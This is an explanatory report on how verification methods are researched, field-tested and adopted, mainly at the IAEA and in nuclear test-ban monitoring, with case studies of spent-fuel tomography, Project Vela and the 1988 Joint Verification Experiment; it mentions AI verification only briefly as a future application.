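# How new verification technology is researched, field-tested and adopted, from nuclear inspection to AI

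## What a new inspection method must pass before it is used routinely

Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, using evidence that goes beyond the party's own word. Inspectors have worked in nuclear facilities for this purpose since 1962. Every method they use, from sealed cameras to chemical tests on dust, began as a research project. Before inspectors could rely on each one, somebody had to pay for its development, test it in a working plant, get governments to consent, and arrange training and spare parts. Researchers now propose similar checks on artificial intelligence, but most of this work has yet to be done there.

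A gamma-ray detector that works in a laboratory needs much more testing before inspectors can use it routinely. The detector identifies uranium or plutonium by the energy of the radiation that the material gives off. In the laboratory, a physicist checks its reading against a sample of known composition, and nobody there gains from a wrong result. In a plant that belongs to a state which has promised not to make nuclear weapons, the operator controls the building and the electricity, and for much of the year no inspector is there. If a reading suggests that the state broke its promise, its government will argue that the detector was faulty, badly calibrated or contaminated. If the state is cheating, its engineers may have tampered with the equipment beforehand. The reading is evidence against the government only if inspectors can rule out these possibilities.

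Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, addressed this problem in instruments that inspectors share with plant operators. People often ask whether anyone has ever tampered with inspectors' data. Without adequate protective measures, they wrote, the only valid answer is "I don't know", and an inspectorate that must give that answer cannot defend its conclusions. They told designers to assume an opponent who has the resources of a state, knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy to practise on. They also warned that adding authentication (proof that data came unaltered from the right sensor) to a finished design is expensive and sometimes impossible. A detector built only to measure well may therefore have to be redesigned.

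### The organisations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience with this. Its safeguards are measures for checking that states use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, carries out the inspections. A Board of Governors, made up of member states, approves safeguards measures and recommends the budget. The agency's founding Statute also lets the Board approve other verification activities, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

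The IAEA's regular budget comes from its members' assessed dues, while extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary money or help. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) proposed a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for the running costs of nuclear verification. The total was the same as in 2025 because member states had agreed to leave out an adjustment for rising prices. It also lists about €51.3 million of further verification needs for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover, equal to roughly 30 per cent of the verification budget. The agency can meet those needs only if governments or other donors volunteer the money.

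The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The organisation usually known as the CTBTO is formally a preparatory commission, funded by its members to get the verification system ready. It already operates monitoring stations around the world that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. Its staff can also develop, test and rehearse methods for on-site inspections, which are searches of a defined area for evidence of a nuclear explosion, but nobody can request a real inspection until the treaty enters into force.

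AI verification means checking, by technical or procedural means, claims about how AI systems are trained or run. A developer might claim that a training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing, or that the model customers now use is the same one that passed a safety test. A data centre's owner might claim that its chips are in their recorded locations and are doing only the declared work. As of late 2026, no international body appears to have the authority, inspectors and budget to check such claims, so researchers are developing methods before there is a body to use them.

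### Seven stages

The table divides the path into seven stages and gives the usual pattern at the IAEA, which has the fullest written procedure.

| Stage | Who acts | Who pays | What can stop a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Secretariat staff | Regular budget | Other needs rank higher, or no donor takes it up |
| Research | National laboratories, universities, companies | Mostly national governments | The idea fails, or the sponsor loses interest |
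| Prototype | The developer, then independent reviewers | Mostly national governments | A cheat could defeat it |
| Field trial | Secretariat, developer, plant operator and host government | Donors, the host and the Secretariat together | No plant will host it, it disrupts work, or its results are poor |
| Adoption decision | Secretariat for equipment; Board of Governors for new measures | Regular budget | Cost, legal objections or distrust |
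| Routine use | Ordinary inspectors and technicians | Regular budget, with voluntary help | Too few trained staff or spare parts, or no continuing money |
| Later revision | Secretariat and developers | Both kinds of money | No replacement is ready when the old version wears out |

The first stage is a formal ranking of needs. For the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the safeguards department consulted all its divisions and ranked the capabilities they requested by five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, effort against impact, the size of the risk, and urgency. Senior managers reviewed the ranking, and 17 capabilities became top priorities for outside help. The department describes each need as a result to be achieved and leaves the choice of device open. One need is the ability to detect, in real time, the production of highly enriched uranium at a plant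 declared to make only low-enriched uranium. A laboratory could propose a radiation monitor, a chemical method or an entirely new approach.

The IAEA's then head of safeguards wrote in the agency's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2018—2019* (2018) that it "has no dedicated budget for research and development". The agency also does not own all the nuclear plants and materials it would need to test equipment. It relies on Member State Support Programmes, through which individual governments give money, equipment, experts or test sites for safeguards work. A new method therefore needs a government willing to sponsor it as well as an inspector who wants it, and that government's national interests can affect which problems get attention.

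Haddal, DeLand and colleagues give the fullest account of the middle stages in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a 2017 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They divide the life of a piece of safeguards equipment into nine steps, from requirements to retirement. Two of these steps have no counterpart in ordinary commercial products. One is a vulnerability review, in which independent specialists look for weaknesses that someone could use to cheat. The reviewers work under a different national support programme from the one developing the equipment, so that no programme reviews its own work. Haddal and colleagues recommend a new review after any change to the design, because the change can introduce new weaknesses.

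The other unusual step is safeguards authorisation, the IAEA's own quality check. Staff confirm that the equipment does what its users asked for, and that somebody has assessed its data security, ease of use and likely reliability. They also check that the agency has dealt with training needs and that the manuals exist, since even a good instrument fails this step without one. Before a system that runs without an inspector goes into a plant, staff also test it at headquarters, typically for 90 days, which was then the usual gap between inspectors' visits.

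A prototype must go through a field trial before it is authorised. The trial tests one method in the real conditions in which inspectors would use it. The IAEA puts prototypes into operating plants, where staff find out whether inspectors can handle them, how much they disrupt the plant's work and what worries the operator. Several candidates may be tested for the same job at once. An article in Nuclear Engineering International, apparently from the late 1990s, described three digital camera systems, from France, Germany and the United States, that were all in extensive field tests as possible successors to the IAEA's analogue video equipment.

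Two papers on nuclear safeguards equipment agree that the delay in reaching routine use comes largely after somebody has shown that the technology works. *Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA*, a conference paper from about 1983, drew on the American support programme and found that new equipment had often needed "a surprisingly long time" to reach routine use. Field tests involving all the interested parties, and technical support while the agency was buying the equipment, had helped most. More than thirty years later, Haddal and colleagues reported that authorisation alone often takes several years. They worried that equipment designed then might lack the protection it would need against cyber attacks five to ten years later. Both papers report the experience of people on the American side, and neither gives a measured average for the time taken.

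Engineers often track a technology's progress by technology readiness levels, a NASA-developed scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (the system works in operation). The scale is useful for the early stages, but it measures technical maturity, not whether a government will accept the result.

Routine use means regular use by ordinary inspectors, with trained staff, spare parts, quality control and a continuing budget. A method can still change once it is in routine use. The IAEA used one portable gamma-ray analyser for about 15 years and then brought in two successors. The German support programme developed one from scratch, and the other was a commercial product that the agency tested, which shows that a method can start at the field trial if industry has already done the research. Both successors relied on the same physics as the old analyser, but the German one ran three times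 as long on a battery and weighed 680 grams.

### Trials, exercises and adoption decisions

Field trials and exercises test different things, and success in either does not settle whether inspectors may use a method, though people often confuse the two and treat it as if it did. A field trial tests whether the method gives the right result under the conditions of the trial. An exercise rehearses a whole inspection, to test whether a team can get its equipment through customs, agree with its hosts on where it may go, work safely for weeks and write a report that withstands scrutiny. Late equipment can spoil an exercise even when the instruments are excellent, and an exercise can go smoothly with an instrument that would have missed the violation, because nobody on the team was measuring how often the instrument errs.

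An adoption decision is a governing body's or Secretariat's formal approval of a method for use in inspections. At the IAEA, who decides depends on what the method requires of states. The Secretariat can authorise a better camera through its own quality procedure, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes as the established route for equipment and software. Governments must agree to any new rights for inspectors. In May 1997 the Board of Governors adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a template agreement that significantly broadened the agency's role, but it binds only states that conclude a protocol of their own.

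Good results help at either level but do not guarantee acceptance. A government may accept that a method works and still object to its price, the commercial secrets it might expose or the precedent it sets. Tolk and Zendel explained that when equipment is shared with an operator, the IAEA's head of safeguards must approve each arrangement separately. Each approval requires a vulnerability analysis of the system as the parties will use it, in addition to the one done when the agency first authorised the instrument.

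### False alarms and missed violations

Any inspection method can raise a false alarm, indicating a violation where there was none, or miss a violation that did occur. Inspectors can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, no measurement of plutonium is exact, so inspectors who react to every small gap between the declared and measured amounts will accuse honest operators. If they react only to large gaps, a state can avoid detection by taking small amounts over a long period.

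The difficulty of this choice depends on the size of the measurement error. According to the IAEA, instruments that measure material without altering it are accurate to within a few per cent, and laboratory analysis is typically accurate to better than 1 per cent. Suppose a store holds 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. An instrument that reads 3 per cent too high would hide the loss of 30 kilograms, and a laboratory method that reads half a per cent too high would hide the loss of 5. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Tolk and Zendel advised inspectors not to share their readings until the operator has made a declaration, because the operator could otherwise adjust the declared figures to fit the error.

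Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across a large system. If each of the IAEA's 3,000 or so yearly field activities included one test with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors would have about 30 false suspicions to investigate every year, each involving a government. Physical precautions can prevent some false alarms. The laboratory that the IAEA opened near Vienna in December 1995 to handle environmental samples, such as dust from inspected plants, has about 100 square metres of clean-room space, because stray particles from one sample could contaminate another and suggest activity that never took place.

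In a field trial at plants where nobody is cheating, the organisers can count false alarms directly, but there are no violations to miss. To measure missed violations, they have to stage some or hire a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the method, and then see what the inspectors miss.

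## Since 1969: National support programmes as the IAEA's research arm

The IAEA has no research budget of its own and can seldom pay for tests of this kind, or provide a plant to run them in, without help. Member governments provide much of that help through their support programmes.

The IAEA's budget is tight because its member states have limited its growth. In 1985 the Geneva Group, made up of the largest contributors to the United Nations, recommended that budgets rise only with inflation. The IAEA has had several larger increases since then, including after the Chernobyl accident, but its budget has otherwise stayed fairly flat while states have built more plants and accepted broader inspections. A government that resists higher dues may still support a particular project, since it can choose the project and spend much of the money in its own laboratories. The IAEA cannot use voluntary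 contributions to pay for inspections directly, so a donor cannot buy extra inspections of a rival.

The other reason is that nobody can properly test a device for checking spent reactor fuel without the fuel itself, which is dangerously radioactive and usually belongs to an electricity company. Only a country with reactors can provide it, and only if the operator agrees.

### How the arrangement grew

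The IAEA's safeguards research programme dates from 1969, a year before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and began to bring many more states under inspection. The United States set up the first national support programme, which began in 1977 according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. Britain followed in 1981. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) listed 21 programmes. Two years later there were 22, and the IAEA's list of January 2026 has 24, from 23 countries and the European Commission.

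Only about one in eight of the 190 states where the IAEA applies safeguards has a support programme. The group includes all five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and most of the others run nuclear power stations. South Africa is the only African member.

Since 2001 the IAEA has issued a Development and Implementation Support Programme, now every two years, to tell these donors what work it wants done. Each edition consists of about two dozen plans for technical fields such as cameras, seals or sample analysis. The plans break down into more than 300 tasks, according to *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* from the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory, which runs the British programme for the government's energy department. IAEA staff carry out some of the tasks and the support programmes carry out the rest.

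A second series of documents covers longer-term needs. In January 2013 the IAEA issued a research and development plan for 2012 to 2023, and in 2022 it renamed the series "resource mobilization priorities". The 17 top priorities described in the previous section come from the 2026 edition. The new name fits better because the IAEA now asks for much more than research. Its 2026 priorities include replacement instruments for laboratories, staff who understand machine learning, and a way to keep working after a massive cyber attack. The IAEA sorts the help it wants into five kinds: money, collaboration (including access to plants), expert staff, research, and equipment or materials.

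### From request to instrument

When IAEA staff need something, such as a better way to count fuel rods, they write a task proposal. Once the safeguards department has approved it, a coordination team sends it to the national programmes that might help. The British programme compares each proposal with its own priorities and with what British organisations can do, then accepts or declines it. In March 2024, it accepted a task on small modular reactors. At least 50 designs for these reactors were then under consideration, and the IAEA wanted to work out how to inspect them before anyone built them. Several governments may also accept the same proposal and run it as a joint task, which spreads the cost and gives the developers access to more than one country's plants.

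Once a task is accepted, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the donor appoints a point of contact. They hold a first meeting, and the task officer settles the plan in consultation with the donor's representative. A laboratory or company then builds the prototype. Both sides write status reports and meet at least once a year to review them. A field trial also needs a host, and donors are better placed to find one because they can often approach power stations in their own country.

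IAEA staff judge whether the task has met its objective. When it has, the task officer writes a closing report on what it produced, what both sides learned and how the department is using the outcome. Everyone involved must agree that the task is complete. The IAEA therefore has most control at the beginning and end of a task, while the donor decides how much money and effort go into the work between.

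Once a device is finished, the IAEA still has to authorise it, buy copies, teach people to use it and keep it in repair, and any of these can require more outside help. Training, for example, requires access to real plants where inspectors can practise. In 2008 the IAEA asked Britain for access to the enrichment plants at Capenhurst, including the halls that hold the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The resulting course teaches inspectors how to carry out unannounced visits to such plants, and now rotates between the enrichment company Urenco's sites in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. UKNNL also describes a course in which former diplomats teach senior inspectors to negotiate, since a plant's managers or government officials may dispute what an inspector plans to do.

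### Experts paid by their governments

A cost-free expert is a specialist who works as an IAEA official while a government or institution pays the salary and overheads. The three British experts who started between 2020 and 2024 each began with a two-year term. For part-time work, the IAEA can instead use consultants, whose employers normally keep paying them.

A cost-free expert is meant to bring in a rare skill for a limited period, but the need for it can last much longer. National programmes in Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada studied ways to find undeclared nuclear plants in commercial satellite images. Such studies led the IAEA to open its own imagery unit in 2001. Britain first supplied an analyst and from 2003 helped to buy images and equipment. In January 2020 it sent another analyst as a cost-free expert, and it later extended that post to January 2025, so a donor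 was still paying for one of the people who did the unit's ordinary work more than 20 years after it opened.

Some cost-free experts do little work on technology. One of the British posts, which began in March 2023, was for a communications officer whose duties included preparing background material for speeches. The IAEA first included cost-free experts and junior professional officers in its two-year programme for 2018–2019, so earlier editions understated how much it relied on donors for staff.

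### What the help costs

The clearest figures are for verification work that the IAEA considers necessary but cannot fund from its regular budget. The first three rows below come from the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022), and the last repeats the 2026 figure from the previous section.

| Period | Needs outside the regular budget | Average per year |
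|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | €45.7 million | €22.9 million |
| 2020–2021 | €65.6 million | €32.8 million |
| 2022–2023 | €69.1 million | €34.6 million |
| 2026 | €51.3 million | €51.3 million |

The yearly figure has more than doubled. Part of the rise reflects higher prices, and the IAEA may not have counted exactly the same things each time, so the comparison is rough.

The figures leave out much of the help donors give. The IAEA says it cannot easily total the value of equipment and software from national research, the use of nuclear plants for tests and training, or the work of outside experts. When a national laboratory spends years on a detector, most of the cost never passes through the IAEA's accounts. Any estimate of the American share has the same problem.

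Britain reports providing over £5 million, in cash and in kind, for more than 35 tasks between April 2021 and March 2024. This averages about £1.7 million a year, or £140,000 per task over the whole period. The support covered laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples, two centres that collect published information about states' nuclear industries, and training and experts. Britain also supplied statisticians to help the IAEA make better use of past measurements. Yet the UKNNL report's chapter on developing and assessing instruments contains only two tasks, a contribution to the upkeep of the IAEA's software and advice on managing equipment over its lifetime.

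The British programme is therefore only partly a research arm, and the same seems true of the others as a group. The IAEA's list of their recent achievements includes the analysis of over 1,000 samples, more than 90 different training courses a year and the maintenance of 16 custom software applications. The only new instrument on the list is a robot that moves across the surface of a storage pool and checks the spent fuel below. It had recently passed its first field test. National laboratories had earlier helped field-test environmental sampling, and many of the samples they now analyse are collected that way.

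In 2022 the IAEA reported that information technology had overtaken inspection equipment as the safeguards department's largest expense after staff. A donor's most useful contribution may therefore be money for software.

### Passive gamma emission tomography

One instrument for checking spent fuel shows how long the whole process can take. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of roughly 100 to 300 thin rods. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so a state that wanted some secretly might remove a few rods and leave the rest of the assembly in place. Passive gamma emission tomography images a cross-section of the assembly using the gamma rays the fuel gives off. According to an undated IAEA article, it can confirm that no rods are missing even from an assembly in a closed container, which the agency's other tools for spent fuel cannot do.

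Work on the idea began in the 1980s, according to *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Emission and Attenuation in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (Backholm, Bubba and colleagues, 2019). Most of the later dates in the table come from *Effect of Gamma-Ray Energy on Image Quality in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (Bélanger-Champagne, Peura and colleagues).

| Date | Step | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
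| From the 1980s | Early development | IAEA and several member states |
| Before the prototype | Studies of how to find missing rods | Finland, then Finland, Sweden and Hungary together |
| 2004 | Work on a full prototype begins | Joint task of several support programmes |
| 2009–2014 | Four test campaigns | The same joint task |
| 2015–2016 | New detectors, electronics and software | GBS Elektronik, a German company, with the IAEA |
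| Early 2017 | Further trials | Power stations in Finland and Sweden |
| December 2017 | Approval for inspections | IAEA |
| January 2026 | A "next generation device" is a top priority | IAEA, seeking donors |

The instrument is a watertight steel ring that surrounds the fuel assembly in the storage pool. Inside the ring, two banks of 87 small detectors face each other across the fuel. Each bank sits behind ten centimetres of tungsten with narrow slits, so each detector receives radiation mainly from one thin strip of the assembly. A motor turns both banks through a full circle, and the detectors count gamma rays for 0.8 seconds at each degree, which takes just under five minutes. Software combines the 360 views into a picture, much as a hospital scanner does.

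*A Prototype for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, reported that the first version could detect a single missing or substituted rod in two types of fuel. The instrument was not approved until three years later, after the developers had replaced the detectors and electronics and taken it back to working power stations.

In early 2017 they measured 26 items in the fuel pool at Loviisa in Finland and 18 at Olkiluoto, the country's other nuclear power station. The intense radiation caused some detectors to give readings that stayed too high or too low as the fuel's radiation varied. Laboratories rarely have sources strong enough to reveal this fault or to calibrate against it, so Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues had to correct the data using the measurements themselves. They replaced the worst readings with the average from neighbouring detectors and adjusted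 the others on the principle that, over a full turn, each detector should count almost as many gamma rays as the ones beside it.

The greater difficulty is that uranium absorbs gamma rays. At the main energy the instrument measures, this weakens radiation from the middle of a bundle about a hundredfold before it gets out. The software also blurs neighbouring rods into any gap. A missing rod near the centre therefore appears as a faint "ghost" rod instead of an empty space.

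Higher-energy rays escape more easily, but europium-154, one of their main sources, loses half its activity every 8.6 years, while caesium-137, which emits lower-energy rays, takes 30 years. Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues compared the two energy ranges in fuel of different ages. For one type of fuel from Olkiluoto, the higher range gave better contrast at every age examined, up to ten years out of the reactor. For the Soviet-designed fuel at Loviisa, the higher range was better up to 18.5 years, and the two were equal at 24.5 years.

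The researchers wanted to measure how clearly a missing rod would show up. The two power stations had extremely few assemblies with missing rods, so the team used positions near the centre that contain water by design. They calculated *D*, the average difference in brightness between the water position and nearby rods, and *S*, the spread in brightness among the rods. A gap stands out clearly if *D*/*S* is greater than 3. At lower values, someone reading the picture could mistake normal variation for a missing rod or overlook a real gap.

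The centre of the bundle is a demanding place to test, because the surrounding fuel absorbs most of the signal. But the researchers knew where the water was, and a cheating state would probably put something in the gap. Backholm and colleagues point out that this could be fresh fuel, which absorbs gamma rays strongly but emits hardly any, or other metal that has become radioactive in a reactor. Water is a poor stand-in for either. They nevertheless describe the instrument as able to identify single missing or replaced rods reliably in three common types of fuel, between about 2 and 27 years after removal from the reactor. *Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Using Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)*, a conference paper, claims only that the instrument can detect a single defective rod "in many cases", which fits the evidence from the Finnish trials better.

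Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues reported that the IAEA approved the instrument before there was an established method for deciding from an image whether a rod was missing. The IAEA then asked for better image processing so that inspectors could count and locate missing rods more accurately.

Software could make better pictures if it knew exactly where the rods and water were, and the power station could supply the drawings. Inspectors try to use as little of this information as possible, because it could bias or mislead their check. The approved version makes a first picture, uses it to estimate where the rods are and how much they absorb, and then calculates a second picture. Backholm and colleagues tried to work out emission and absorption together. Their program looks for two maps, λ for emission and μ for absorption, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

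‖*F*(λ, μ) − *m*‖² + penalties

Here *m* is the set of measured counts, and *F*(λ, μ) is the set of counts the two maps would produce. The penalties count against unlikely maps, such as those that change abruptly from one point to the next. In a comparison using simulated data, the program was much better than a standard method at telling spent, missing and fresh rods apart.

Rasmus Backholm, who did most of this work as a master's student, also submitted the results to the IAEA's public technology challenge on tomographic reconstruction, according to the Helsinki Institute of Physics' *Looking inside spent nuclear fuel*. In these challenges, the agency invites outsiders to solve a problem. A contest suits this kind of problem because entrants need data and a computer but no access to a fuel pool. The IAEA still has to turn a successful entry into software that inspectors can use and technicians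 can maintain.

Adoption after 2017 was gradual. The conference paper reported four deployments at fuel pools in Finland and Sweden, and the IAEA's article described the agency as still in the early stages of adopting the instrument. The IAEA and the European Commission have since obtained a stock of the devices from an industrial supplier. The IAEA authorised the instrument only for attended use, meaning an inspector must be present to operate it.

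The largest planned use had not begun by late 2025, more than 20 years after work on the prototype started and almost eight years after the approval. That use is in Finland, which is preparing to bury its spent fuel deep underground at Olkiluoto. Inspectors need to take all their measurements before burial because the fuel will be practically impossible to reach afterwards. In *Non Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, a paper for a talk in October 2025, Rimppi expected the company responsible, Posiva, to begin operations "in the coming years". Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, has developed a second device, which uses neutrons, to complement the pictures.

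### Donors' priorities and the cost of upkeep

Because support is voluntary, governments can choose the work that interests them. Finland's plan to bury its spent fuel was a major reason for designing the tomography instrument, and it gave the country a motive to continue the work for decades. The IAEA wanted a better check on spent fuel anyway, but its other needs may not match a donor's interests. The IAEA tells prospective donors that a support programme involves no annual commitments, and the British programme can decline any proposal.

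One strength of the system is that the IAEA's staff write the proposals, agree the plan with the donor and report on the result. This protects them well against a laboratory that wants to push its favourite invention on inspectors, but it doesn't help when the IAEA has a need that no donor will agree to address.

It is harder to tell whether a few states dominate, since a count of 24 programmes doesn't show how large each one is. The circle of specialists is small. The paper by Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues had seven authors, of whom two worked at the IAEA, one at STUK and four at a physics institute in Helsinki. One of those four had since moved to the IAEA. Close cooperation helps developers build what inspectors need, but it also means that some of the people best able to judge an instrument have helped to make it. In this case, the instrument will also check fuel in the country that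 did much of the work. One useful protection, described by Haddal and colleagues, is the IAEA's practice of having a different national programme look for ways to cheat a device. Joint tasks also help, because each country's experts can examine the others' work.

The objection about upkeep has the most evidence. Donors like to pay for something new, but an instrument in use needs spare parts and trained people every year. Tomography did get past the prototype stage, and an industrial supplier now makes the devices and two inspectorates have them. But in January 2026 the IAEA sought outside help with, among other needs, its ability to train inspectors to measure spent fuel inside working plants and its ability to plan and maintain its technology over the long term. Routine use depends on both abilities, though neither is a research problem.

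The IAEA has begun an initiative to make this money more predictable. It wants some governments to become "sustaining" donors that would commit long-term support to particular areas, such as training or laboratories. It is also exploring a fund or similar arrangement through which private companies could give money, services or equipment for innovation projects. A wider range of donors would make the agency less vulnerable when one government loses interest. But if the companies include builders or operators of nuclear plants, the IAEA would be taking gifts from businesses whose plants it inspects, and it would need rules to keep them out of decisions about the instruments.

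## 1959 to 1996: Test-ban research, a joint experiment and trial networks

The IAEA's donors mostly improve existing inspections, but research on detecting nuclear tests began before there was a treaty to verify. In July 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. They had few worries about detecting explosions in the atmosphere or under the sea. But when a bomb explodes deep underground, rock can trap the radioactive debris and leave only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test in Nevada. Its yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

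They recommended a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion. Further American tests that autumn suggested that the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that by the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already agreed, in 1963, to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests partly because they thought seismologists could not monitor them.

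### Project Vela

In March 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. Congress provided the money. The Department of Defense began the research programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959 and ran it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). Its goals were to detect smaller explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes and develop techniques for on-site inspection. The programme also paid for satellites to watch for explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

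The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. Much of this went to building and running arrays, groups of seismometers used together to detect weak signals. ARPA's yearly seismic budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, before rising to $18 million in 1982. The yearly figures from 1970 to 1987 add up to $262 million, bringing the total to about $464 million before adjusting for inflation. Universities received around $6 million a year until 1983.

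Before Vela, most seismologists worked from paper records that people outside their own institution rarely saw, and their instruments could not record both strong and weak signals. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, with standard instruments. The stations recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, and their data supported the theory of global tectonics that transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s. Seismologists therefore had scientific reasons to use the network whether or not governments agreed to a test ban.

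The project met its technical goal fairly quickly. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network that the Geneva experts recommended. A comprehensive treaty took almost 30 years more. Politics also limited the research. Vela's planners wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to test their methods, but the Soviet Union feared that these would help American weapon designers. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so the planners postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely and used chemical ones.

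### The dispute over Soviet yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Detecting such a large explosion was easy, but the two sides also had to measure it. Seismologists first work out its magnitude from the size of the seismic waves at distant stations, then convert this into a yield, *q*, with a formula of the form

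magnitude = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction for the test site

The correction matters because hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not. Richards and Zavales quote later published formulas that give the magnitude of a test with a yield of *q* kilotons as 3.92 + 0.81 log *q* in Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log *q* at the main Soviet testing area. A 150-kiloton Soviet test would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who put that number into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

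American officials had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made false alarms more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, found that all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded 150 kilotons.

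As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have let seismologists correct their formulas. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Senate twice failed to ratify the treaty. Some senators objected that nobody could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

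Even with the right correction, some random error remained. Officials described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Averaging independent types of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty. If each of *Z* methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = exp(ln *K* / √*Z*)

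With *K* = 2, combining two methods gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. The other types of wave were easier to use with stations inside the Soviet Union, but few people in the 1970s expected the Soviet government to allow such stations.

President Reagan preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments measure how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second, and analysts estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

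The Reagan administration predicted in 1986 that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. It based this on four experiments in Nevada and limited the claim to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. The method needs careful preparation because, at a depth of 700 metres, misjudging the distance between the cable and the explosion by one metre changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurements. CORRTEX is also of limited use for a complete ban, since nobody can install a cable next to a secret test.

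### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments agreed at their Washington summit in December 1987 to try the methods together, and signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. Each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the yield.

This required access that neither side had given before. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada, and six of them were there during three earlier American tests that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site by then. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* shows specialists from both countries gathered around the test container at Semipalatinsk before it was lowered into the hole. The Soviet Union also gave the United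 States the yields of five earlier tests.

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. The United States had apparently violated the treaty according to CORRTEX, the method American officials favoured, but not according to the seismic method they distrusted. American officials insisted that the test was below the limit.

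The readings don't show that seismology was more accurate. If CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield as low as 125. The governments did not publish a full set of measurements, so outsiders could not compare the methods properly. The American government also refused to release the yield of the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, although van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had given permission. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that sued unsuccessfully for the data, so he and van der Vink were not neutral observers. But without the unpublished figures, nobody outside the two governments could check the official account.

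In a statement that day, held by the Reagan Library, the White House said the two tests had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, described methods of this kind as more intrusive than seismic ones, and one of them does involve drilling beside a nuclear device.

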